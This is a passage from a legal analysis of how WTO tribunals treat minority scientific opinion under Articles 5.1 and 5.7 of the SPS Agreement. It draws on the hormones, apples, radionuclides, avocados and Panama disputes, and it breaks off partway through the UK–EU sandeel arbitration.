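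Some sham bans break the treaty's other rules, so a panel can rule against them without testing the science. The 2008 blog post says many commentators prefer Article 5.5, on consistency between similar risks, and Article 5.6, on unnecessary restrictions, as more direct checks. It suggests that panels have favoured Article 5.1 because they would rather appeal to science than be seen weighing trade against health themselves.

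These rules can still miss protectionism, however. Hoekman and Trachtman point out that a product rule can protect domestic firms even when it applies equally to everyone. If local farmers have never used a certain hormone, a ban on it does not affect them but shuts out foreign competitors who depend on it. Such a ban need not formally discriminate, and if the government says it accepts no risk at all, no milder measure will meet its goal. Only an examination of the evidence can then show whether the risk is real enough to justify the ban, so complete deference would leave exporters unprotected in the cases where a government has hidden its motives best.

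## When does disagreement make the evidence insufficient?

A government without a full risk assessment can still defend a health measure under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. The European Communities (EC) chose not to rely on Article 5.7 when it defended its hormone ban in the 1990s, and it lost. After funding new research, it replaced the ban with a 2003 directive that banned oestradiol-17β on the basis of a risk assessment and the other five hormones only provisionally, under Article 5.7. The EC said it had found risks from those five but lacked the data for a complete assessment. The United States and Canada replied that the data were ample.

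International experts had already assessed all six hormones, so the EC could not claim that nobody had studied them. Its case depended on whether a reputable scientist who doubts the existing studies can make the evidence insufficient, even if most of the field considers it complete.

### Two conditions for adopting a measure and two for keeping it

The first sentence of Article 5.7 sets two conditions for adopting a measure. The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the government must act on "available pertinent information", which may come from international organisations or other members' measures. The second sentence requires the government to then seek the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk, and to review the measure within a reasonable period. A government that fails any of the four conditions is in breach, according to the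 WTO Appellate Body's *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999).

To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan required exporters to test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety of fruit. When this rule was challenged at the WTO, the panel was willing to assume that the evidence was insufficient, according to Mercurio and Shao (2010) in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*. Japan still lost, because it had not looked for information on whether the rule was appropriate, and after 50 years it could hardly claim to have reviewed the measure within a reasonable period.

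The condition about pertinent information is easy to meet. In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body required only some evidence that a risk may exist and a "rational and objective relationship" between that evidence and the measure. But a government with no evidence of danger cannot use Article 5.7, however little anyone knows about the product. Mercurio and Shao point out that tribunals had not explained how pertinent information differs from scientific evidence. Pertinent information might include an expert opinion that no other scientist has reviewed, or even a survey of consumers' fears.

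### Uncertain evidence and insufficient evidence

In *Japan – Apples* (2003), a dispute over fire blight, the WTO Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient if a government cannot use it to adequately carry out the risk assessment it would otherwise have to produce, whether quantitative or qualitative. A panel therefore has to ask what the assessor needs to find out. In this case, it was how likely fire blight was to enter Japan on American apples, establish itself and spread.

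Japan argued that Article 5.7 covered both "new uncertainty", which arises when someone identifies a new risk, and "unresolved uncertainty", which remains after long research, as Japan said it did for fire blight. The Appellate Body rejected this reading because the provision refers to insufficient evidence, and insufficiency and uncertainty "are not interchangeable". The panel had found that studies and practical experience of fire blight had accumulated over 200 years. Its experts had strong and increasing confidence in the evidence that mature, symptomless apples posed a negligible risk. Japan could therefore have carried out a risk assessment despite any remaining doubts.

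Dr Lucier's estimate of the cancer risk from treated meat, which ranged from zero to one in a million, helps show the difference between uncertain and insufficient evidence. The estimate is very uncertain, but an assessor can report it and leave the government to decide whether to tolerate the risk. If nobody had known how much oestrogen the meat contained, he could not have calculated even a range. Article 5.7 is meant for a government in that position.

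The amount of research also does not determine whether the evidence is sufficient. The Appellate Body accepted that scientists may study a question at length without producing reliable or conclusive results, and that Article 5.7 then applies. This gave Japan much of what it wanted in principle, but Japan lost on the facts because it had not persuaded the panel that the research on fire blight was inconclusive.

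Under the same definition, a government should find it harder in a food case to show that the evidence does not permit a risk assessment, because the assessment requires less evidence. Annex A(4) requires a government assessing a plant disease to evaluate how likely the disease is to arrive and spread, but for a residue in food it requires only an evaluation of the potential for harm.

### How one minority view can support either route

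The WTO Appellate Body held in paragraph 677 of the 2008 ruling that scientific controversy alone does not make the evidence insufficient, because a full risk assessment may rest on a minority view. When scientists disagree about a risk but the evidence still allows a proper assessment, the government can side with the minority under Article 5.1.

Article 5.7 applies where gaps in the evidence prevent a government from reaching "a sufficiently objective conclusion in relation to risk". A minority view can expose such a gap if it is qualified and respected and "puts into question the relationship between the relevant scientific evidence and the conclusions" about risk, so that nobody can make a sufficiently objective assessment from the existing evidence. The government may then adopt a provisional measure on the basis of that view.

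The choice between the two routes depends on what the dissenters have found. The two unknown vets ran a feeding trial that linked the fungicide on grapes to nerve damage, so they have reached their own conclusion about the risk. Even if most toxicologists consider the fungicide safe, the government can base a risk assessment on the trial, include the majority's view, and ban the grapes under Article 5.1.

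Suppose instead a chemist shows that the instrument used in all the earlier safety studies cannot detect the substance the fungicide turns into on ripe fruit. A government can then no longer use those studies to estimate how much of the substance children swallow, and her paper neither supplies that figure nor shows that the grapes harm anyone. If there is also some sign that the substance may be toxic, the government can restrict the grapes under Article 5.7 while it measures the dose. Once it has the measurements, the chemist's work may become part of a full assessment.

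A government may plead both articles, one as a fallback for the other, as Japan did in the apples dispute and the EC did in 2008. This is awkward when both arguments concern the same risk, because the government has to claim that its evidence supports an assessment but also, in case the panel disagrees, that no adequate assessment is possible.

The Appellate Body rejected the EC's argument that any measure not based on a risk assessment must fall under Article 5.7. A government may be able to assess the risk and find none, or find one small enough to tolerate. It may also have no pertinent information pointing to a risk. In these situations, neither Article 5.1 nor Article 5.7 supports a measure. A government also may not make the evidence appear insufficient by ignoring the majority opinion, since it must consider relevant evidence from every qualified and respected source.

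Paragraph 677 leaves open who decides that an objective assessment has become impossible. On one reading, a reputable scientist only has to raise a serious doubt for the evidence to be insufficient. On another, the panel must check whether the doubt prevents an objective assessment, which lets the majority's experts reply that they can still assess the risk. Later passages favour the first reading, because the Appellate Body wrote there that it "suffices" for new developments to call into question whether the evidence still permits an objective assessment, so a government need not prove that it doesn't.

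### The "critical mass" test

The 2008 panel had set a much higher threshold. It held that where international standards exist, a government needs a "critical mass" of new evidence to call the existing evidence insufficient, enough to challenge the "fundamental precepts" of what scientists already know. When the EC asked where this test came from, the panel cited a dictionary definition of "critical mass" from nuclear physics, the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going. It added that it was not asking for enough evidence to carry out a new risk assessment, since requiring that much would make Article 5.7 meaningless.

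The EC objected that a single good study could cast doubt on earlier evidence. It also argued that under the panel's test the evidence would go directly from insufficient to sufficient. Mercurio and Shao similarly question why a government with a critical mass of evidence against the existing science would need a provisional measure. Canada defended the high threshold because it believed the evidence had been good enough to support the international standards.

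The parties did agree that sufficient evidence can become insufficient. The United States gave the example of a new pathway by which a risk might arise, and Canada mentioned harm at lower doses and new sources of exposure. The earlier panel in *EC – Biotech* (2006) had made this hard to establish. Several European countries had restricted genetically modified crops that the EC had already assessed and approved. The panel held that the existing assessments showed the evidence was sufficient, which ruled out Article 5.7. Mercurio and Shao object that, under this approach, new evidence of danger could never justify a provisional measure once an assessment was complete.

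The Appellate Body reversed the critical mass test. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to paradigm shifts, which transform how a field understands its subject. Small advances do not make evidence insufficient, and neither does the possibility of more research, which always exists. But paradigm shifts are rare, and a government that had to wait for one could hardly ever use Article 5.7. Under paragraph 703, a government may act when new evidence from a qualified and respected source "puts into question the relationship" between the existing evidence and the conclusions about risk.

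The Appellate Body did not say how serious a doubt must be to make the evidence insufficient, or how a panel should treat a doubt that most experts consider answerable. It did work through one example in detail.

### The oestrogen assay and children

The case that hormone-treated meat is safe rests partly on comparing the residues in the meat with the hormones that people's own bodies produce. The comparison is least reassuring for young children, who produce very little. Suppose a portion of meat adds one unit of oestradiol to a boy's daily production. If his body makes 100 units, the meat adds 1 per cent, but if earlier tests overestimated his production and he makes only 5 units, it adds 20 per cent.

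Klein, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Estrogen levels in childhood determined by an ultrasensitive recombinant cell bioassay*, developed a new oestradiol test for research unrelated to meat. They suspected that girls have more oestradiol than boys even before puberty, which might explain why girls reach puberty earlier, but existing tests were not sensitive enough to check. According to the EC's 1999 scientific opinion, the new test was 100 times more sensitive than the older radioimmunoassays and found considerably less oestradiol in children. The EC argued that JECFA, the joint FAO/WHO committee on food additives, had relied on the older figures in its assessments and so had not established that the meat was safe for children.

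The panel concluded that the study did not overturn the fundamental precepts of existing knowledge. A later EC opinion acknowledged that nobody had yet validated the new method, and one of the panel's experts, Dr Boobis, questioned the study. The panel also noted that the test measured only oestradiol, while the provisional ban covered the other five hormones.

The Appellate Body held that the panel had asked the wrong question. Whether or not the panel believed Klein and colleagues, it should have considered whether their results cast doubt on the assessments that used the older figures. Several experts had told it that they might:

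- Dr Sippell, who called the new methods a "quantum leap", considered the available data insufficient. If children produce less oestrogen, he said, the risk from outside sources is much higher.
- Dr De Brabander would not call JECFA's data bad, but said nobody knew that they were good until someone checked them with modern methods.
- Dr Guttenplan thought the sensitivity of children was perhaps the most important issue to address.
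- Even Dr Boobis accepted that boys' levels were probably lower than scientists had assumed, though not as low as the study had first reported.

The panel's point about the other five hormones was stronger, since a measurement of oestradiol reveals nothing directly about zeranol. But the EC's scientists had relied on the uncertainty about children's hormone production when they concluded that they could set no safe threshold for any of the six. At the hearing, the EC added that some scientists consider natural hormone levels relevant to synthetic hormones with similar effects. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have explored this connection.

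In 1998, the EC's cancer studies failed because they did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. Klein and colleagues did not examine meat either, but the Appellate Body did not hold that against their study. A government needs evidence about a particular risk to establish it, but may be able to show a gap in the existing assessment with a study of something else that undermines one of the assessment's assumptions. This makes Article 5.7 considerably more useful to a minority whose expertise lies in a neighbouring field.

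The Appellate Body never decided whether the evidence on the five hormones was insufficient. It cited the panel's many errors and the "highly contested nature of the facts", and made no finding on whether the provisional ban was lawful. The example therefore shows what kind of evidence a panel must take seriously, but not how much of it is needed to establish insufficiency.

Later measurements have supported the doubts about the older tests. Frederiksen, Johannsen and colleagues (2019), in *Sex-specific Estrogen Levels and Reference Intervals from Infancy to Late Adulthood*, used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, on blood from 1,838 healthy people. They judged that most earlier immunoassay results were probably wrong, especially at low concentrations. They detected oestradiol in 68 per cent of samples from prepubertal girls but only 22 per cent of those from prepubertal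 boys, which fits the difference that Klein and colleagues had reported. Their method could not confirm the exact figure for boys, because the earlier estimate of about 1.5 picomoles per litre is below its detection limit of about 4. The minority was right to distrust the old measurements, but the study did not examine meat, so the minority may still be wrong about the danger to children who eat it.

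### International standards and the level of protection

The panel had used JECFA's assessments as a "benchmark" for sufficient evidence. Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to an international standard is presumed to comply with the treaty. The panel inferred that the risk assessments behind those standards must comply too, and so must rest on sufficient evidence. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this inference because the presumption does not count against governments that choose a higher level of protection than the standard provides. Article 5.7 also allows governments to base provisional measures on information from international organisations, so the drafters cannot have thought that such information always made the evidence sufficient.

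A complaining government may still submit JECFA's work to show that a competent body once considered the evidence good enough for an assessment. The Appellate Body called that work probative but not "dispositive", so the government with the ban may rebut it, for example by showing that new research has overtaken the evidence or that the earlier assessors examined a different question.

The level of protection a government chooses can affect whether the evidence is sufficient, because a government that tolerates less risk has to rule out smaller risks. The panel was right that a danger is no larger because people are more afraid of it, but this does not show that a government's tolerance for risk must have no influence on whether the evidence is sufficient, as the panel had held. Suppose 3,000 people eat the treated grapes and none falls ill. By a standard statistical rule, scientists can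 then be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about one in 1,000. This may satisfy a government that tolerates a risk of that size. A government that tolerates only one in a million would need about three million people, with none falling ill, for the same confidence.

The Appellate Body accepted a limited version of this point and reversed the panel. A government that aims for more protection than the international standard may have to do research that the international body did not need, so its choice can affect the scope and methods of the assessment. At the oral hearing, even the United States and Canada conceded that this choice may play some role. The Appellate Body added that the choice does not predetermine whether the evidence is sufficient, and that deciding this must remain "a rigorous and objective process". *Independence of Experts and Standards for Evaluation of Scientific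 Evidence* (2010), a case note on the ruling, likewise argues that the assessor's conclusions must be defensible on valid methodological grounds.

Without that limit, a government could make any evidence insufficient by announcing that it accepts no risk, because no study can exclude every possibility of harm. The EC came close to arguing this when it told the panel that the data behind JECFA's evaluations were insufficient for a government that wanted no risk from unnecessary residues in meat. A government in its position should have to name the missing research, such as measurements in children, and explain why its level of protection requires it.

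### The search for the missing evidence

From the day a government adopts a provisional measure, it must make best efforts to fill the gaps in the evidence, by doing research or by gathering information from international organisations and other sources. It should be able to identify what is missing and what steps it will take. The information must be "germane" to the specific risk, but the government need not predict or guarantee the results. Mercurio and Shao suggest that panels may also consider how much research a poorer country can afford, though no tribunal had yet had to decide this when they wrote.

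In the hormones dispute, the EC had to identify the gaps in the evidence on the five hormones, and the panel was entitled to examine only the gaps the EC named. The EC bore this burden partly because, unusually, it was claiming to have corrected an earlier breach. Even so, the Appellate Body found that the panel had wrongly allocated the burden of proof.

Governments have more leeway in an emergency. According to paragraph 680 of the 2008 ruling, a government will then act on limited information, and a panel will judge its later research and review in light of "the exigencies of the emergency". The panel may therefore expect less of the government and allow it more time, but the government must still investigate.

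Andrew Lang, a trade lawyer, objects to making these later duties conditions of the right to act. As Mercurio and Shao summarise Lang (2008), the rule has an absurd result. If a government has good grounds for a provisional measure but neglects its research, it loses the protection of Article 5.7 and falls under Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment, even though everyone agrees the evidence does not permit one. Lang would treat research and review as separate duties that arise once a government uses its right. Presumably a government in breach would then have to start the research but could keep the measure in the meantime.

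Mercurio and Shao prefer Lang's reading and see a hint of it in the emergency remark, which seems to separate the decision to act from the later duties. The hint is faint, and in the same ruling the Appellate Body described research and review as "conditions for maintaining" a provisional measure, the reading Lang criticises. A government would be unwise to neglect its research in the hope that a panel will adopt Lang's view.

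### Uncertainty that never resolves

According to the 2008 ruling, insufficiency is "not a perennial state, but rather a transitory one", which lasts until the government obtains the evidence for a more objective assessment. This assumes that the evidence can eventually be found. Some harms take decades to appear and have many possible causes, and studies of them may keep producing conflicting results. In *EC – Biotech*, the EC argued that genetically modified crops were at the frontiers of science and that their future effects were far less certain than those of fire blight. In 2005, David Winickoff and colleagues proposed a considerably longer "reasonable period" for review where scientists have little certainty and little agreement.

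Mercurio and Shao think that reading is possible but doubt that a panel would adopt it. They expect a panel to consider how hard the information is to obtain when it judges the government's research, but not to create a special category of slow sciences with longer deadlines. In their view, a government can keep a provisional measure for an extended period only if it keeps establishing that the evidence is still insufficient.

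A provisional measure could last for decades. The treaty sets no expiry date, the Appellate Body does not require the research to succeed, and under *Japan – Apples* evidence can remain insufficient even after a great deal of study. But the government has to keep looking for the missing evidence, and each review gives opponents of the measure another chance to show that a risk assessment has become possible. If new studies resolve the dissenting scientists' objection, the government must either identify another gap in the evidence or defend the measure with a full risk assessment.

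## How have WTO panels applied the test since 2008?

No government has yet won a contested WTO ruling because a tribunal accepted its minority view of the science. The 2008 test covers a government's scientific sources, its reasoning from them and the link to the measure. Governments have since lost mainly because of their reasoning, and panels have seldom had to decide whether a dissenting scientist was respectable.

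### Where Australia's apple assessment failed

Australia banned New Zealand apples in the early 1920s after fire blight broke out in Auckland, and the ban was still in place when New Zealand made its fourth request for access in 1999. Australian officials then spent more than six years on a risk assessment. According to Schropp's *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)* (2012), the 16 import requirements that resulted were so expensive for New Zealand's growers that they amounted to a ban.

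The assessors assumed that 150 million apples would arrive each year, estimated that 3.9 per cent would carry fire blight, and simulated how the disease might reach Australian plants and spread. The simulation gave a probability of between 0.0087 and 0.18, with a median of 0.044. They labelled this probability "very low" and the likely damage "high". A table they had designed converted these labels into an overall risk of "low", one grade above the "very low" risk that Australia tolerates. Overstating the risk by one grade could therefore decide whether Australia restricted the apples at all.

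The panel reviewed the assessment with the help of seven experts. The assessors had divided the harvest and export of an apple into eight steps, and the panel found too little evidence for their estimates at four of them. It also objected to the range they used for "negligible" events, from zero to one in a million. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is one in two million, and such an event would happen about 75 times among 150 million apples. The panel concluded that flaws in the method had magnified the estimated risk, and that the assessors had tended to exaggerate the damage.

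Australia appealed, and asked for the leniency that the 2008 test gives to minority science. Its assessors had used expert judgement where evidence was limited or the biology was highly variable. Australia argued that a panel should accept such a judgement if it fell within a range that scientists would consider legitimate. New Zealand replied that, under that approach, nobody would check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence.

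In *Australia – Apples* (2010), the Appellate Body agreed with New Zealand. It distinguished the scientific evidence, such as published studies of fire blight, from the conclusions that the assessors drew from it. A panel may ask only whether the evidence is legitimate science. It must examine the assessors' reasoning, including their expert judgement, more closely, because it can tell whether a conclusion rests on the evidence only by following how they reached it.

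This limits what a government gains from a minority view. In the grape example, the two unknown vets' feeding trial is evidence. If officials then estimate how much fungicide children swallow, that estimate is reasoning, and the panel can check whether the data support it. The government cannot claim the same respect for its estimate as for the vets' trial.

In paragraph 221 of *Australia – Apples*, the Appellate Body said that the check on sources may matter more when a government relies on minority opinions. But neither side had asked it to rule on the panel's treatment of Australia's sources, so the case adds almost nothing on how to recognise a respectable minority.

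#### Intermediate conclusions and expert judgement

Australia also objected that the panel had faulted its intermediate estimates when only the final conclusion mattered. The Appellate Body replied that a panel cannot review the conclusion without reviewing the steps that led to it. Australia's assessors had given no separate reasons for their overall result, so a panel that ignored the steps would have had "virtually no basis" for a review. Errors also compound when estimates are multiplied. If an assessor doubles each of five probabilities, their product is 32 times too high. The faults together were serious enough to ruin the assessment, so the panel did not have to show, as Australia had argued it did, that any one of them was serious enough alone.

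Assessors may still use expert judgement under uncertainty, but they must explain how they reached it and may not ignore existing evidence. Australia argued that international guidelines on plant pests required assessors only to record where they had used judgement and the uncertainty that made it necessary. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the guidelines call for documentation of the whole analysis. It also held that the phrase "as appropriate to the circumstances" in Article 5.1 did not excuse the missing explanations. Australia had carried out a partly numerical risk assessment, which suggested that it considered the evidence sufficient. A government that considers the evidence insufficient can turn to Article 5.7.

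Australia did better under Article 5.6, which prohibits unnecessary restrictions. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that milder measures would have been enough, but could not decide the point itself. IELP Blog's *Australia* (2010) reproduces the passage explaining that the panel had been too cautious. A panel should avoid de novo review when it examines a risk assessment, but under Article 5.6 it has to judge for itself whether the milder measure would meet the government's level of protection. A panel may therefore uphold a risk assessment that relies on a minority view and still conclude, from its own reading of the evidence, that something less than a ban would be enough.

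At the meeting that adopted the reports in December 2010, Australia complained that the Appellate Body had introduced a "significant element of uncertainty" into the standard of review (University of Reading, 2010). Australia still complied, and within six months its officials had drafted a new assessment, which found that New Zealand's normal commercial practices kept the risk low enough without additional quarantine measures. The ban then ended after about ninety years (Lewis, 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*).

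### Should some judgements be off limits?

Schropp, an economist, largely agrees with the outcome of *Australia – Apples* but thinks the Appellate Body set no limits on how panels review risk assessments. It told panels not to decide whether a risk assessment is correct, but then approved a review that had criticized every relevant element of one, from the basic method to the scores for damage. He asks how letting a panel question everything differs from letting it rule that the whole assessment is wrong.

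In Schropp's view, many choices in an assessment have no correct answer. An assessor has to decide which harms to count, whether to look at them from the position of growers or consumers, and how to weigh a rare disaster against a frequent nuisance. Illness, lost income and dead trees have no common unit, and people with different values will rank them differently even if they agree on the facts. Schropp would bar panels from challenging such choices, including the choice between numbers and a qualitative description, but panels would still look for miscalculations, inconsistencies and unexplained steps.

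Schropp argues that when assessors say facts are missing, the panel should first check whether they are. If scientists have already established those facts, he calls the gap "fake" and says the assessors' judgement should fail. He counts twelve places where the Appellate Body compared conclusions with the evidence the assessors "relied upon". A panel cannot expose a fake gap with that comparison, because it leaves out the studies the assessors ignored. The Appellate Body later wrote of the "available" evidence instead, which solves the problem, though Schropp complains that it did not acknowledge the change.

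Some of the gaps in Australia's evidence were probably real. Its assessors had to estimate how likely each of five kinds of apple handler or user was to bring an infected apple near each of four groups of plants, and presumably nobody had studied those 20 combinations. In such a case, Schropp would ask whether the assessors worked systematically, documented what they did and gave coherent reasons, rather than whether existing studies supported their estimates.

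Schropp's proposal would help a government that has carefully estimated something nobody has measured. It would do less for dissenters who distrust the existing measurements, because the panel and its experts decide whether there is a gap in the evidence, and experts who side with the majority will probably say that existing studies have filled it. The limits of the assessors' discretion are also hard to define. Schropp would let them choose which harms to include, but would fault them for leaving out an important one without a detailed explanation. Australia would still have lost under his test, because the panel found that Australia's assessors had used judgement where evidence was available.

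### Korea's restrictions after Fukushima

Korea kept its measures after an appeal in 2019, but not because of the 2008 test. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Korea banned certain Japanese fish, later extended the ban, and demanded additional radioactivity tests on Japanese food. Japan argued that Korea was discriminating and restricting trade more than it needed to. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the parties never disputed whether the measures rested on scientific principles. The panel largely agreed with Japan in the WTO's *Korea* (2018), the first ruling in *Korea – Radionuclides*.

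The panel relied heavily on measurements of food to decide whether Korea's restrictions were discriminatory. Korea allowed up to 100 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, and when it extended its restrictions in 2013, fewer than 1 per cent of Japanese samples generally exceeded that limit. The panel also reasoned that, after decades of nuclear tests and accidents, food from anywhere in the world could be contaminated.

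In April 2019, the WTO Appellate Body held that the panel had focused too narrowly on the products themselves. Article 2.3 of the SPS Agreement forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail, and those conditions include the state of the territory the food comes from. The panel had noted that radioactive material can be more concentrated near its source and that some had settled on the seabed off Fukushima. The Appellate Body said the panel should have considered these facts even if they had not yet affected the fish.

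This reasoning could help a government that fears a harm before anyone has measured it, because reassuring test results do not settle the question. But the reasoning concerns discrimination, and the Appellate Body did not apply it to the duty to assess risk under Article 5.1. The Appellate Body reversed or declared moot the panel's findings on discrimination, unnecessary restrictions and Article 5.7. The only remaining breach was Korea's failure to publish its measures properly. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the reports on 26 April 2019.

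That day Japan said its substantive claims had failed because of "technical faults" in the panel's reasoning (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Statement by Japan*, 2019). Brewster and Fischer likewise attribute Korea's victory to procedure. The Appellate Body had found fault with the panel but had not found that Korea was right about the fish.

### Costa Rica's sources

*Costa Rica – Avocados* (2022) comes closest to a ruling on who counts as a respectable source. Costa Rica had restricted imports of fresh avocados from Mexico to keep out the avocado sunblotch viroid, which causes disease in avocado trees. RIETI reports that the panel held that several of the scientific sources behind Costa Rica's risk assessment were not legitimate science. The panel also held that a government's discretion in choosing its sources has limits and that it could review the choice objectively. Some scholars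 had argued that this discretion is wide, since governments need not follow majority scientific opinion.

The WTO panel also faulted Costa Rica's reasoning. It concluded that the assessment had not taken account of available scientific evidence, how common the relevant pests and diseases were, or economic factors such as the sales growers might lose and the cost of controlling the viroid. These flaws would have put the restrictions in breach of the treaty even if every source had been respectable.

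The panel also found discrimination, because Costa Rica was stricter with imported avocados than with its own, in which the viroid was likely to be present. According to Kobayashi's (小林) Japanese commentary, *コスタリカ－メキシコ産生アボカドに対する輸入制限措置*, the panel accepted neither Mexico's claim that the viroid existed in Costa Rica nor Costa Rica's claim that it did not.

The panel was more lenient about the level of protection. As Kobayashi notes, a government may describe its level in words as vague as "highest" if it explains consistently what they mean. Mexico also failed to prove that Costa Rica's requirements were stricter than needed to achieve that level. Costa Rica might therefore be able to keep similar requirements if it produced a sound assessment and stopped favouring its own growers. Costa Rica accepted the ruling, according to Reuters' *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica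 over avocados*.

IELP Blog's *Two Recent Developments in DSU Article 25 Arbitration Arrangements* (2022) raises the question of whether the SPS Agreement is the best way to settle such disputes, because the report runs to 474 pages.

### Panama's provisional measures

In 2019 and 2020 Panama stopped imports of Costa Rican strawberries, pineapples, bananas, plantains, dairy products and meat. It defended its restrictions on fruit as provisional measures, arguing that the scientific evidence was insufficient. A panel rejected that defence in December 2024, according to The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024).

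Accounts differ on why the strawberry ban failed. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Panama Restrictions on Costa Rican Ag Violates WTO Rules Dispute Panel Says* (2024), the panel held that Panama had enough information to assess the risk from oxamyl, a pesticide. Panama's notice of appeal, the WTO's *Panama* (2025), says the panel found that the ban was not based on "available pertinent information". The panel had accepted two Codex guidelines as pertinent and found that the ban was not based on them. Panama objects that the guidelines are too general to address the specific risk. Either finding is enough to defeat a provisional measure.

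Panama said its measure on bananas was meant to keep out tropical race 4, a fungus that attacks banana plants. The panel concluded from Panama's own notes to Costa Rica that the measure addressed unspecified plant-health risks. It found that the evidence on those risks was not insufficient. Other governments have reason to name the danger when they act, because a panel may not believe them if they name it later.

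The panel also found all four restrictions stricter than necessary, because Costa Rica had proposed conditions under which trade could continue. A better scientific case alone would therefore not have made them lawful. Panama did not mention any dissenting scientist in its appeal. The ruling appears to be the latest on a contested SPS measure.

### The record so far

| Dispute | Result for the government with the measure | What decided it |
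| --- | --- | --- |
| *EC – Hormones* (1998) | Lost | No study of the specific risk supported the dissenting opinion |
| *Continued Suspension* (2008) | No finding on whether the ban was lawful | The panel had made too many errors, and the facts were too contested |
| *Australia – Apples* (2010) | Lost | The evidence did not support the assessors' estimates |
| *Korea – Radionuclides* (2019) | Won on most points | The panel's reasoning was faulty |
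| *Costa Rica – Avocados* (2022) | Lost | Some sources were not legitimate science, and the assessors ignored evidence |
| Panama's import restrictions (2024) | Lost, then appealed | The provisional measures did not meet Article 5.7, and milder measures were available |

India, the United States and Russia also lost disputes over animal diseases between 2014 and 2017, and none of those outcomes depended on a minority scientific opinion. The European Communities came closest to winning by relying on such an opinion in the 2008 hormones ruling, in which the Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against the ban but did not decide whether the ban was lawful.

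Measures fail most often because the evidence does not adequately support the conclusion. In 1998 the cancer studies were too general to support the conclusion about meat, and in 2010 the estimates went beyond what was known about fire blight. The panel clearly rejected the sources themselves only in the avocados dispute. A government that relies on dissenters should therefore worry at least as much about its own officials' reasoning as about the dissenters' reputation.

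These losses do not show that panels are hostile to minority science. Most of the governments were defending old restrictions on familiar pests, and several had local growers who stood to gain from the restrictions. A government with a strong dissenting study and a careful assessment may also persuade its trading partners to settle, or never face a complaint. The 1998 rule remains in force, but no case since then has directly tested it.

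### What happens without an Appellate Body

Panama appealed on 24 January 2025 and acknowledged in its notice that the Appellate Body had no members to hear the case. A month later, the EU said that appeal is a right but that using it this way "amounts to effectively blocking this dispute" (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2025*, 2025). In November, the EU itself appealed against a ruling about its duties on Indonesian steel (Bahamas Trade Info, *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*, 2025). The United States did the same after a panel ruled against its clean-energy tax credits in January 2026 (Naidu, *Into the Void*, 2026).

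WTO remedies make such appeals attractive. They apply only to the future, and the WTO authorises them only once a dispute has passed through the whole appeal process, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains. A government that appeals to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, therefore owes nothing for the delay. Costa Rica has had to turn to diplomacy in its dispute with Panama, which its president, Laura Fernández, has handed to her foreign minister, according to Newsroom Panama's *Panama Calls for Fair Competition*.

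In practice, this helps a government acting on a minority view, because its measure can survive even if the panel finds the science worthless. But a win may also have little legal value. If a panel accepted the minority view, the complaining government too could appeal into the void, and the Dispute Settlement Body would never adopt the ruling that the rule's supporters have been waiting for.

Under the interim arrangement that nineteen members announced in April 2020, appeals between participating governments go to arbitrators, so neither side can block a ruling by appealing it. Costa Rica and Mexico both participate, so Costa Rica could not have blocked the avocados ruling this way. Panama had not joined when it appealed. The risk a government takes by relying on dissenting scientists therefore depends partly on which government brings the complaint.

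A WTO ruling formally settles only the dispute between the parties, but panels have long treated the Appellate Body's reasoning as guidance. The avocados panel still applied the standard of "legitimate science" more than two years after the Appellate Body had stopped working. The United States defers less to this case law. In March 2025 its trade representative again accused panels and the Appellate Body of adding to or diminishing members' rights, according to METI, Japan's trade ministry. In a dispute of its own, the United States could ask a panel to reinterpret Article 5.1.

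If a panel did so, nobody could correct it outside the interim arrangement. Nobody can give a general answer to the questions the Appellate Body left open either, such as whether a graver danger lowers the amount of evidence a government needs, so different panels may answer them differently. Negotiators produced a reform text of more than 40 pages, but ministers did not settle the matter at their thirteenth conference. They met again in Yaoundé in March 2026, and the Appellate Body still has no members.

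## Do tribunals outside the WTO accept contested science?

Tribunals outside the WTO have accepted uncertain science, but two recent rulings give little direct support to a government that relies on a scientific minority. In April 2025 the United Kingdom successfully defended the science behind a fishing ban, although the arbitrators thought the main prediction was probably too optimistic. Four months earlier, Mexico lost a dispute over genetically engineered corn because it had no adequate risk assessment. Both disputes arose under regional trade agreements with no appeal stage, so the losing government could not block the ruling by appealing to a body that is unable to hear the case, as can happen at the WTO.

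### The sandeel ban

Sandeel are small, eel-like fish that seabirds, seals and larger fish eat, and that fishing boats catch for fishmeal and oil. On 26 March 2024 the British and Scottish governments closed the English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to sandeel fishing, mainly to leave more food for wildlife. The closure applied to every vessel, but the UK had given its own boats no sandeel quota since 2021, so the loss fell on the EU's fleet. Danish fishers hold 96 per cent of the EU's quota (Howe, Bruc and Maltese Zuffo, *Fishing in Uncharted Waters*, 2025).

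The EU complained under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA), which has governed its trade with the UK since Brexit. The TCA lets each side manage fishing in its own waters, but requires it to base its measures on the "best available scientific advice" and to have regard to the principle of applying proportionate and non-discriminatory measures. In its written submission, the European Union (2024) argued that the ban met neither requirement and therefore also breached the EU's right to fish in UK waters.

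Three arbitrators heard the case, known as *UK–Sandeel*, including David Unterhalter, who had presided over the 2008 hormones appeal. The EU filed the Appellate Body's 2008 report as a legal authority. It had needed a lenient standard in 2008 to protect its hormone ban, but now it quoted the report's requirement of scientific and methodological rigour against the UK. It still acknowledged that WTO law does not require a government's evidence to reflect a majority view.

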